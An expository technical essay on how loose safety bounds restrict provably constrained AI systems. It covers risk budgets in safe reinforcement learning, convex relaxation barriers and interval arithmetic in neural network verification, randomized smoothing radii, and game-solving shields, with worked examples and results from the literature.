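# How loose safety bounds limit what provably constrained AI systems can do

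## What a safety bound guarantees and how looseness removes safe options

A provably constrained AI system may act only in ways its designers can prove safe. They might have to prove, for example, that an image classifier's answer won't change when someone alters a few pixels, or that a drone will stay clear of buildings in a gusty wind. Engineers can rarely calculate the real danger of a behaviour exactly, so they calculate an upper limit on it and allow the behaviour if the limit is low enough. Because this limit tends to be higher than the real danger, some safe behaviours fail the test. The system may then have to take a longer route or never attempt a task.

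### Policies, risks and bounds

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it receives on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Control engineers describe the same problem as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward.

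The same terms apply to an image classifier. Its policy is the rule that turns an image into a label, and its value is its accuracy. The danger comes from a perturbation, a small change to the input such as shifting each pixel's brightness by up to a fixed amount.

The true risk of a policy is its actual worst-case outcome or probability of failure, and it is usually unknown. A safety bound is a provable upper limit on that risk under stated assumptions. Looseness is the gap between the bound and the true risk, and a tight bound is one with a small gap.

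Suppose a system may use a policy π only if B(π), an upper bound on the policy's true risk r(π), is no higher than some threshold Δ. Since r(π) ≤ B(π), every permitted policy has r(π) ≤ Δ and is therefore truly safe. But when r(π) ≤ Δ < B(π), the policy is safe and the system still may not use it. The permitted policies are therefore a subset of the truly safe ones, so the best permitted policy can match the best safe policy but never beat it. A method with a loose bound is still sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe policy safe if its assumptions hold, but it is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove every safe policy safe.

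*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, points out that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that engineers put into the problem. It also ranks constraints by strength. A hard constraint holds in every case the assumptions allow, a probabilistic constraint holds with a stated probability, and a soft constraint only penalises violations, so it guarantees nothing. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) gave a path planner a moderate penalty for hitting an obstacle and ran it with the obstacle in 100 random places. The probability of a collision ranged from 9.6% to 100%, because going straight through sometimes scored better than going round, even with the penalty.

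### Three policies under a 1% cap

Suppose a system may fail in at most 1% of its runs and can choose among three policies. Policy A has a true failure rate of 0.9% and a value of 100, policy B has a rate of 0.4% and a value of 80, and policy C has a rate of 0.1% and a value of 50. All three meet the 1% limit, so the value the system obtains depends only on how far the bound overstates their failure rates.

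| Bound as a multiple of the true risk | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C | Best permitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 80 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 12 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% | nothing allowed |

Between these rows, a bound can loosen considerably without removing any options, because an option is lost only when the bound crosses that option's threshold. A drops out once the bound exceeds the truth by more than about 11%, B at a factor of 2.5, and C at a factor of 10. Cutting the overstatement from a factor of 2.4 to 1.2 takes real mathematical work, but the system earns 80 before and after. A further cut to 1.1 makes A available again and raises the earnings to 100.

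A bound that overstates every risk by a factor k has the same effect as an exact bound with the cap divided by k, so experiments that vary the cap also show the effect of looseness. In one simulation by Ono and colleagues, a vehicle had to cross a room, either through a narrow passage beside an obstacle or by a detour. With a 10% cap on collision risk, the planner chose the passage, which took 1.21 in control effort. With a 1% cap it chose the detour, which took 3.64, and with a 0.1% cap it kept to the detour with wider margins, which took 3.84. A tenfold overstatement under the 10% cap would therefore have tripled the control effort, and a further tenfold overstatement would have added only about 5%.

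The three-policy example is simpler than most real cases. Real systems often have a continuum of policies, and they lose value gradually as well as in jumps. Bounds also don't usually overstate every policy's risk by the same factor. If the looseness falls mainly on the most capable policies, a bound that looks tight on average can still forbid those policies.

### Splitting a risk budget over many steps

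A cap on risk often applies to a whole task, while the system chooses one action at a time. The standard way to divide the cap among the steps is to use Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the limits on the steps add up to 1%, the risk for the whole task is at most 1%, so an even split over 1,000 steps gives each step a limit of 0.001%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this rule to turn one limit on a whole plan into many smaller ones.

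An even split can forbid a policy that concentrates its risk in one step, even if its total risk is well under the cap. Suppose all of policy B's 0.4% risk comes from a single tight corner. At that corner, B needs 400 times the step's allowance, so the even split forbids it.

Replacing the overall budget with a comfortable cap on each step's risk does not solve the problem, because small risks accumulate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has about a 93% chance of disaster overall. Designers also have to decide what period the budget covers. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) defines the cap as a fixed amount plus a further amount for every step, so it can apply to a single task or, for example, to each million steps of operation.

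How much looseness the summing introduces depends on how often failures happen together. Ono and colleagues work out the extremes. If no two failures can happen together, the sum is exact. If all the failures always happen together, the true risk is the budget divided by the number of steps, which for 1,000 steps means 0.001% against a bound of 1%. If failures are independent, the true risk is about 0.995%, so the bound is nearly exact. They argue that practical problems lie closer to the extreme where the sum is exact, which seems right for collisions with separate obstacles.

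The larger waste comes from risk allowance that goes unused because most steps of a route pass nowhere near an obstacle. Ono and colleagues compare this with a racing driver, who gains time by cutting the margin at a corner but not on the straight. They tested a simulated vehicle with a 1% cap on the risk of failure, again with an obstacle in 100 random places. When the allowance was split evenly across steps, the true failure rate averaged 0.022%, some 45 times below the cap, and the objective that the planner minimises averaged 0.726. When the planner optimised the split, the failure rate rose to 0.95% or 0.96%, still within the cap, and the objective fell to between 0.666 and 0.672, depending on whether the planner counted on feedback to correct errors along the way. The objective was lower with the optimised split in every run, but the plan took 25 to 55 seconds to compute instead of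 0.4.

In this case, a 45-fold gap therefore led to a loss of only about 8%, and nobody could have predicted that loss from the size of the gap.

Aviation regulators use this kind of budget. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from aircraft systems. Dividing that target among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each kill gives the well-known figure of one per billion hours for each condition.

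### Three costs inside one gap

If the example also had a fourth policy that fails 3% of the time and is worth 130, the cap would rule it out no matter how good the proof was. The drop from 130 to 100 is the *loss from the constraint*, which arises because the best policy is truly unsafe. If the bound is twice the true failure rate, the system also loses A and falls to 80. Those 20 points are the *loss from looseness*, which arises because some truly safe policies cannot be proved safe. If the learning algorithm then alternates between B and C instead of settling on B, the average falls to 70. Those 10 points are the *loss from training*, which arises because the algorithm failed to find the best provably safe policy.

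An experimenter who compares only the "unconstrained" system, worth 130, with the "safe" one, worth 70, can't tell whether a loose bound caused the gap of 60. The same gap would appear if the bound were exact and the best truly safe policy were worth 70, and then further work on proofs would be wasted.

Theoretical results can also fail to distinguish necessary corrections from unnecessary ones. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward a policy can lose when a safety filter corrects its actions. The limit depends on how far the filter shifts the policy's choices, and it is the same whether the filter prevented a collision or blocked a harmless manoeuvre.

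Training can also leave the unconstrained baseline short of its best performance, sometimes so far short that the constrained system does better. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to circle as fast as possible inside a wall. The car that learned with a filter, which simulated each proposed move before allowing it, earned more reward than the car that learned without one. The filter could not have raised the best achievable reward, since the unfiltered car was free to drive the same way, but the unfiltered car's learning algorithm had found a worse way to drive.

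Separating the effect of looseness from the effect of the cap itself requires a third system, one that obeys the same cap but uses the true risk. Bengio and colleagues built one in simulation. Their agent played a ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too large, and a guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. One guardrail used the true probability instead of an estimate. The most cautious of the others rejected almost every action, even at lenient thresholds, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With the same agent and threshold, how much less it earned than under the true-probability guardrail is due almost entirely to looseness. Outside a simulation, the true risk is seldom known, so this comparison is rarely possible. The sources of looseness are also hard to tell apart. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning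 Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes it as a major practical challenge to determine whether excess caution comes from the form of the proof, from dividing a continuous space into cells, or from approximation error.

### Three ways to tighten a bound

The cleanest remedy is a tighter proof of the same claim. The optimised risk split is an example, since it kept the 1% cap and the same assumptions. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) makes the same type of improvement with less computation, by assigning zero risk to constraints that cannot matter for the chosen route and leaving more for the rest. Tighter proofs usually take more computing time.

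Another remedy is to add data or assumptions. Brunke and colleagues describe a robust controller as one that plans within constraints that leave room for the largest disturbance in a set fixed beforehand. If engineers measure the wind and conclude that gusts are weaker than they had feared, they can shrink that set, and the drone may fly closer to the wall. The controller is still guaranteed not to hit the wall, but the guarantee no longer covers some of the stronger gusts it covered before.

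The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee. A worst-case guarantee covers every case the assumptions allow, while a statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability over sampled data. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) provides a statistical guarantee. Some methods also have an adjustable tradeoff between caution and reward. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), the system has to estimate the safety limit itself, and a single parameter blends pessimistic and optimistic estimates. More pessimistic estimates lead to fewer violations but more lost reward.

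It is easy to set such a parameter so permissively that no guarantee remains. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses the highest estimate of harm among all still plausible theories, and a parameter α sets how plausible a theory must be to count. Raising α excludes more theories and lowers the estimate. Their theorem requires α to be smaller than the prior probability of the true theory. The slot-machine experiment had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any α above roughly 0.001, and at high values the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. Ono and colleagues tested a planner that had the same problem because it checked its cap against only 100 random samples. It achieved the lowest cost of the methods compared, 0.635, but its plans failed 12.4% of the time under a cap of 1%.

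### Four families of guarantee and the evidence about them

Certified robustness proves that no allowed perturbation changes a neural network's answer, and it is mostly applied to classifiers. The looseness comes largely from convex relaxations, which enclose the network's exact behaviour in simple shapes, or from smoothing, which averages the answer over random noise.

Shielded reinforcement learning places a component called a shield between the learning agent and the world. The shield blocks or replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. A permissive shield leaves most safe actions alone. Some researchers, including Oh and colleagues, use "shield" only for versions that work on a simplified finite model and call the rest safety filters.

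In safe exploration, a system starts with a few policies known to be safe and adds others as data narrow its confidence bounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the set will grow to cover other safe policies, but the proof requires an unbroken path to them from the initial ones.

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system could enter, given a bound on disturbances such as wind and model error, and checks whether any of those states is a failure. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) contrast formal verification with falsification, the search for an input that makes the system fail. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

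Theorems can establish that every method of some type must lose capability, or that the loss disappears under ideal conditions. Oh and colleagues prove the second kind of result for an agent that learns behind a perfect filter, which intervenes only when it must. In the long run, the agent does as well as the best safe policy. But perfect filters are rarely available, because calculating them exactly becomes impractical beyond six continuous dimensions. The test environment had more than 40, so Oh and colleagues trained neural approximations instead.

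Experiments can measure which safe options a tighter bound restores by varying the bound while keeping the task and the learner fixed. Their weakness is that experimenters have to estimate the true risk. Ono and colleagues used a million simulated runs for each plan, which is enough to estimate a failure rate near 1% but far too few for a rate of one in a billion.

Experience in service tests a bound's assumptions, but it rarely includes an identical system running without the constraint, so it is hard to tell from experience how much a loose bound restricts the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to the order of one in a billion per flight hour. That limit applies to the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that could cause the condition.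 Under the guidance, meeting the limit is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

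## Theorems on the limits of neural network robustness certificates

A robustness certificate applies to one input of a classifier, which gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. To certify a photograph of a cat, a verifier must show that "cat" scores higher than every other class under all allowed perturbations, which usually change each pixel by at most some amount ε. A sound verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest lead "cat" has under these perturbations and issues a certificate if the bound is positive. If the smallest lead is 0.3 but the verifier computes a bound of −0.1, the image gets no certificate even though it is safe.

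### Why verifiers settle for approximations

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is stable if z keeps the same sign under all allowed perturbations, so that it either always outputs zero or always outputs z. Otherwise, it is unstable. Once a verifier fixes the sign of z at every unstable neuron, the network becomes linear and the smallest lead is easy to find. But 50 unstable neurons have 2^50 combinations of signs, more than a thousand trillion.

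Cleverer methods skip many of the combinations, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to check one input to a network of 300 neurons. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write that exact methods at that time could handle networks of at most about 100,000 neurons, and only if training had limited what the networks could represent.

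Verifiers therefore usually work with a relaxation, a larger set that encloses the network's real behaviour. The certificate stays sound because any property that holds throughout the larger set also holds for the network.

### A two-neuron network by hand

A small network shows how much precision a relaxation can lose. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs the larger. One neuron computes c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), another computes d = ReLU(x₂), and the output is c + d. If x₁ is larger, the sum is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise c is zero and the output is x₂. The exact range of the output is 0 to 1.

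Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so c lies between 0 and 1.
- x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so d does too.
- The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

An output of 2 is impossible because it would need c = 1, which requires x₂ = 0, and d = 1, which requires x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on x₂, so it can't rule out this output.

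The triangle relaxation keeps more information. When l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU(z) is a bent line, and the relaxation encloses it in the triangle defined by ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For c, with l = −1 and u = 1, the third inequality gives c ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. The second neuron is stable, so d is exactly x₂. The output c + d is therefore at most ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point c is actually 0, but the triangle allows values up to ½.

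This network would always obey a safety rule forbidding outputs above 1.2, but neither method could prove it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) obtain the same triangle bound of 1.5 for this network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

Building the network differently would not remove the problem. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so checking two corners of the box gives its exact range. For piecewise linear functions of a single input, however, suitable networks allow exact interval bounds when the function only rises or only falls, and triangle bounds can also be exact when it is convex.

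### The single-neuron barrier

The tightest convex shape around the graph of one ReLU is a triangle. Salman and colleagues showed that a whole family of verifiers, including some that work with the mathematical dual of the problem, cannot prove a tighter bound than the one obtained by putting the best possible triangle around every neuron. This bound is loose partly because the triangles don't capture how neurons in the same layer vary together. Each triangle's width also depends on bounds computed for earlier layers, so looseness accumulates with depth.

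Practical verifiers of the time took shortcuts that kept them from reaching this best bound, which might have explained their poor results. Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the relaxation exactly, with a separate optimisation for each neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processors and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for three networks that read handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or might get wrong under perturbation. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

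| How the network was trained | ε | Errors an attack found | Range from an exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To have a good certificate | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% (exact) | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the fast bound exceeded the attack result by 55 points, and solving the relaxation exactly closed only 10 of them. The attack may have missed some errors, so the remaining gap may not all be looseness. But the exact solver, with a one-hour limit, proved that the true error rate was at most 34.4%. So at least 27% of the test images were safe ones that even the best triangle bound could not certify.

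The third network had been trained to make its own certificate good, and there the best triangle bound was within 3 points of the truth. The same relaxation can thus be nearly useless for one network and adequate for another, which is why the theorems can't settle what happens after training. (In experiments, training with looser bounds has sometimes even produced better networks.)

The barrier also does not cover every convex relaxation of a single neuron. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only the sum z, not the individual inputs that make up z. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) worked out the tightest convex shape in terms of all the inputs to one neuron. In the two-neuron example, their formula adds the limit c ≤ 1 − x₂, so the output c + x₂ is at most 1, which is the exact maximum.

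The full description may need exponentially many inequalities, but finding one that a given point violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs. A fast verifier that used these inequalities outperformed the best possible triangle-based verifier while providing the same guarantee as before, with a modest increase in computation.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

Interval arithmetic is looser than the triangle relaxation. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. The ideal classifier would be robust up to the midpoints, −1 and 1, and networks with a single hidden layer can achieve this. But for every ReLU network that classifies the points this way, there is some interval on which the network is correct throughout but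 interval arithmetic cannot prove that it is correct.

The proof uses the fact that the network's output is negative just outside the interval [−1, 1] and positive just inside it, so by continuity it is 0 at both endpoints. A theorem in the same paper shows that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, some strictly smaller interval between them has interval bounds that include that output. There is therefore an interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 where the true output is always positive but the computed range includes 0. Roughly, the output has to rise and then fall between the two points, so somewhere the network adds a rising quantity to a falling one, and interval arithmetic computes the range as if both could take their worst values at once.

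The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points of alternating class lie 2 apart, and the certificate must cover a distance α around each point. Mirman and colleagues proved that no such network can have interval certificates for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For example, nine points are too many when α = 0.5, even though half the space between neighboring points is left uncovered.

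An earlier theorem by the same three researchers seems to contradict this. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function f on a bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the exact range of f on every box in that region.

The two results are compatible because δ can be arbitrarily small but never zero. For example, the smallest value of the function 1 − |x| on the interval from −0.99 to 0.99 is 0.01, so a network with δ = 0.005 has a positive lower bound there, and interval arithmetic certifies it. Extending the interval to ±0.999 requires a δ about ten times smaller, and therefore a different network. Some network works for each distance short of 1, but no single network works for all of them. The impossibility theorem therefore barely restricts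 a designer who can leave a small region next to the boundary uncertified.

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on which function it computes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give two networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Over that input range, the interval bounds on the output are 0 to 1.5 for one network and 0 to 1, the exact range, for the other.

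The existence theorem implies that for any ordinary network, some interval-certifiable network reaches the same accuracy, up to the tolerance. Finding that network through training may take a lot of computation. Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, proved that constructing such networks is an inherently hard computational problem. The existence theorem therefore rules out one explanation for the poor accuracy of certifiable networks, that no better network exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

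### A barrier for every convex relaxation

The triangle relaxation treats neurons one at a time. Mao and colleagues proved that the barrier remains even for a relaxation that treats all the neurons of a layer jointly and as tightly as possible.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. When both neurons are positive, they add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is 2 − (u₁ + u₂) and can't fall below 1. When one of them is zero, that neuron alone contributes 1 to the output. The true minimum is therefore 1.

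A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The input (−1, −1) produces the pair (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that encloses all the reachable pairs must therefore contain the midpoint of these two, (1, 1), although no input produces it. At (1, 1) the output would be 0. A layerwise relaxation passes only the enclosing set to the later layers, which cannot remove the false point. Every layerwise convex relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less and can't prove, for instance, that the output stays above 0.5.

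The general theorem is that for any error T, there is a ReLU network on which the tightest layerwise relaxation is wrong by at least T. Scaling explains part of this, since multiplying the final weights by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000. But Mao and colleagues show that the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true output. They checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

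Treating several layers jointly would solve this example, but the researchers insert layers that merely copy their inputs, which separates the two halves of the network again. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, a relaxation that treats that fraction jointly fails on some network. The researchers call this the universal convex barrier.

A relaxation that encloses the whole network's behaviour at once can be exact, meaning that it has no relaxation gap. *(DNN)^2* (2026) describes a known exact formulation called a completely positive program. Solving it is in general at least as hard as solving the original NP-hard problem, because it gives the same answer.

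These are worst-case theorems about specially built networks. They show that no convex relaxation is complete by itself, but they don't estimate how loose the bounds will be for a trained image classifier. The digit experiments are better evidence of that.

### Adding neurons or splitting the problem

Mao and colleagues also give two ways around the barrier. One is to add neurons that leave the network's behaviour unchanged. If the output really lies between m and M, extra neurons can clip it to that range. This changes no real output but removes the false values the relaxation allowed, so the bounds become exact. As a verification method this is circular, because the designer must already know m and M. But it does prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that multi-neuron relaxations can bound exactly, whereas the triangle relaxation cannot do this even for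 the maximum of two numbers. The researchers suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations could therefore be more effective, but leave testing this to future work.

The other way is to split the input region into pieces and bound each piece separately. If every piece stays convex as it passes through the layers, a tight layerwise relaxation adds no points that the network can't produce, and the combined bounds are exact. Otherwise, the bounds may not be exact.

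The two-neuron network needs only one split. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the neuron c is stable and the output is x₁. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, c is zero and the output is x₂. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 on each half, so the overall bound falls from 1.5 to 1, the exact value. Plain interval arithmetic would still give 2 on the first half, because it ignores that both neurons depend on x₂.

Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this procedure. They first bound the whole problem with a fast relaxation. If the result is inconclusive, they choose an unstable neuron, split the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and bound both. They drop any case they have proved safe and continue splitting the others. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, it has no relaxation error. The method is complete if it has enough time, and it provides the same worst-case guarantee as before, so all the tightening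 comes from computation.

Branch and bound can double the number of cases with every split. According to *(DNN)^2*, it is effective in many settings but exponential in the worst case. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that scalability depends critically on which neuron is split. A tighter relaxation can also reduce the number of splits. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layerwise relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation. In one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer, although each case takes more computation to solve.

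### The randomized smoothing radius

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g without analyzing the network's internals. To classify an input, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, repeats this many times, and returns the class that f chooses most often. The measure of perturbation size is now the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

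Suppose f returns the correct class with probability p, above one half, when the input is x plus noise. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, the whole distribution of noisy inputs shifts by δ. The certificate must show that f still returns the correct class with probability above one half on the shifted distribution. Since p is the only thing known about f, the proof must hold for the worst classifier with the same p.

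That worst classifier gives the correct class to the points that become least likely after the shift, compared with before. How much likelier a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the correct class on the side that the attacker is moving away from. To capture a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the correct class keeps a share

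Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a class probability p of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than the radius, there is a classifier with the same p whose smoothed answer changes. Earlier formulas for smoothing gave smaller radii under the same assumptions, so the improvement came entirely from a better proof.

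In practice nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from random samples and uses a lower confidence limit, which makes the guarantee statistical. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 samples per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the lower limit on p is then about 99.993%, which caps the radius at roughly 3.8σ.

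Raising σ increases the radius for a given p but also makes the image harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### The penalty for per-pixel perturbations

Many applications require protection against small changes to every pixel at once. If an image has d pixel values and each changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is ε√d. A smoothing certificate of radius R therefore covers per-pixel changes only up to R/√d.

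CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of about 0.009 per value, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Covering eight steps (8/255), a common target, would require a radius of about 1.74. At a class probability of 99%, this requires σ of about 0.75 on a brightness range of 1. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of a brightness step per value.

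This conversion gives the largest per-pixel bound that can be proved from p alone. The worst-case flat boundary can be perpendicular to the direction in which every pixel changes equally, and then shifting every pixel by just over R/√d changes the answer.

Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind does not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, with p held fixed, the certifiable per-pixel radius shrinks at least as fast as σ/√d for any continuous symmetric noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. For uniform noise over a cube, it shrinks like 1/d, faster than for Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues extended the √d limit to all noise distributions, including ones that vary with the input, provided the certificate uses only label probabilities and the noise leaves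 distant inputs distinguishable.

That last condition is strict, because two images can count as distant when only a single pixel changes by a large amount, and an image classifier seldom needs to tell such images apart. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. If the extra pixels only add resolution, averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the added noise, so σ can grow with √d and the per-pixel radius need not shrink. The theorems therefore don't imply that smoothing must become useless as image resolution increases, though the penalty is still severe at CIFAR-10's fixed size.

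### Noise-based and perfect certificates

Cohen and colleagues' formula is tight for the worst classifier with a given p, but the classifier in use is rarely the worst one. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compares a noise-based certificate, which gives the worst result over all classifiers that would respond to the noise in the same way, with a perfect certificate, which gives the worst result over all allowed attacks on the actual smoothed classifier. The difference between them is looseness that a better certificate can remove without changing the classifier.

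The two certificates agree when the boundary between classes is flat, but they can differ greatly when it is sharply curved. Ettedgui and colleagues analyse noise spread evenly over a ball, where the wrong class occupies only an extremely thin cone with its tip at the input. The classifier labels almost every noisy sample correctly before and after an attack, so the perfect certificate stays close to a probability of 1. The noise-based certificate uses no information about points outside the original ball, so it treats them all as belonging to the wrong class. In high dimensions, nearly all of the ball shifted by the attack lies outside the original one, so this certificate falls towards 0.

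The researchers checked for this problem in three real CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with such noise. They enlarged the noise ball slightly and tested whether the probability of the predicted class rose. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, and according to their theory, the standard certificate cannot be perfect for those images. The test does not measure how much larger the certified radius could have been.

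The proposed remedy is to probe the classifier with several noise distributions. Each response rules out some of the classifiers that fitted the earlier responses, so the worst remaining case can only improve. The certifier uses the extra noise only to gather information. The smoothed classifier still uses its original noise, so its accuracy on ordinary images doesn't change. With enough distributions, such as one for each cell of an increasingly fine grid around the input, the certificate can get arbitrarily close to perfect.

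The problem is that the number of distributions grows exponentially with dimension in the general proof. A grid with two cells along each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would have about 10^925 cells. Ettedgui and colleagues show that prior knowledge about the shape of the boundary can drastically reduce this number. Other methods use additional information with less computation, but Yang and colleagues note that one of them, which computes many statistics of the classifier's responses, was 100 times slower than methods that use only p.

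## Theorems on when a shield blocks only unsafe behaviour

Robustness certificates are usually loose even though the verifier has access to every weight in the network. By contrast, a shield provably blocks only unsafe actions if it has an exact model of the environment and a rule that permits no failures. If the rule allows a small probability of failure, the shield also needs information about how much risk the agent has already taken and what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

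### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game. The environment may produce any outcome that its model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield's designer solves the game by working backwards:

1. Start with all the states that are not failures.
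2. Remove every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment could push it out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form the winning region, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the agent inside it.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. With levels counted in whole litres, the first pass removes states with 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for another second, because 2 more litres could flow in. The second pass removes states with 96 litres or more in which it must stay open for another two seconds. By the same reasoning, opening the valve at 94 litres could cause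 an overflow three seconds later, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow could drain 3. Between these limits, the agent can learn whatever schedule saves the most energy.

A shield that blocks only actions that might lead outside the winning region allows as much as any safe shield can, so it loses nothing to looseness. Outside that region, the environment can force a failure, so no safe policy includes an action that might lead there. Any other action leaves a safe action available at the next step, so there is no reason to block it.

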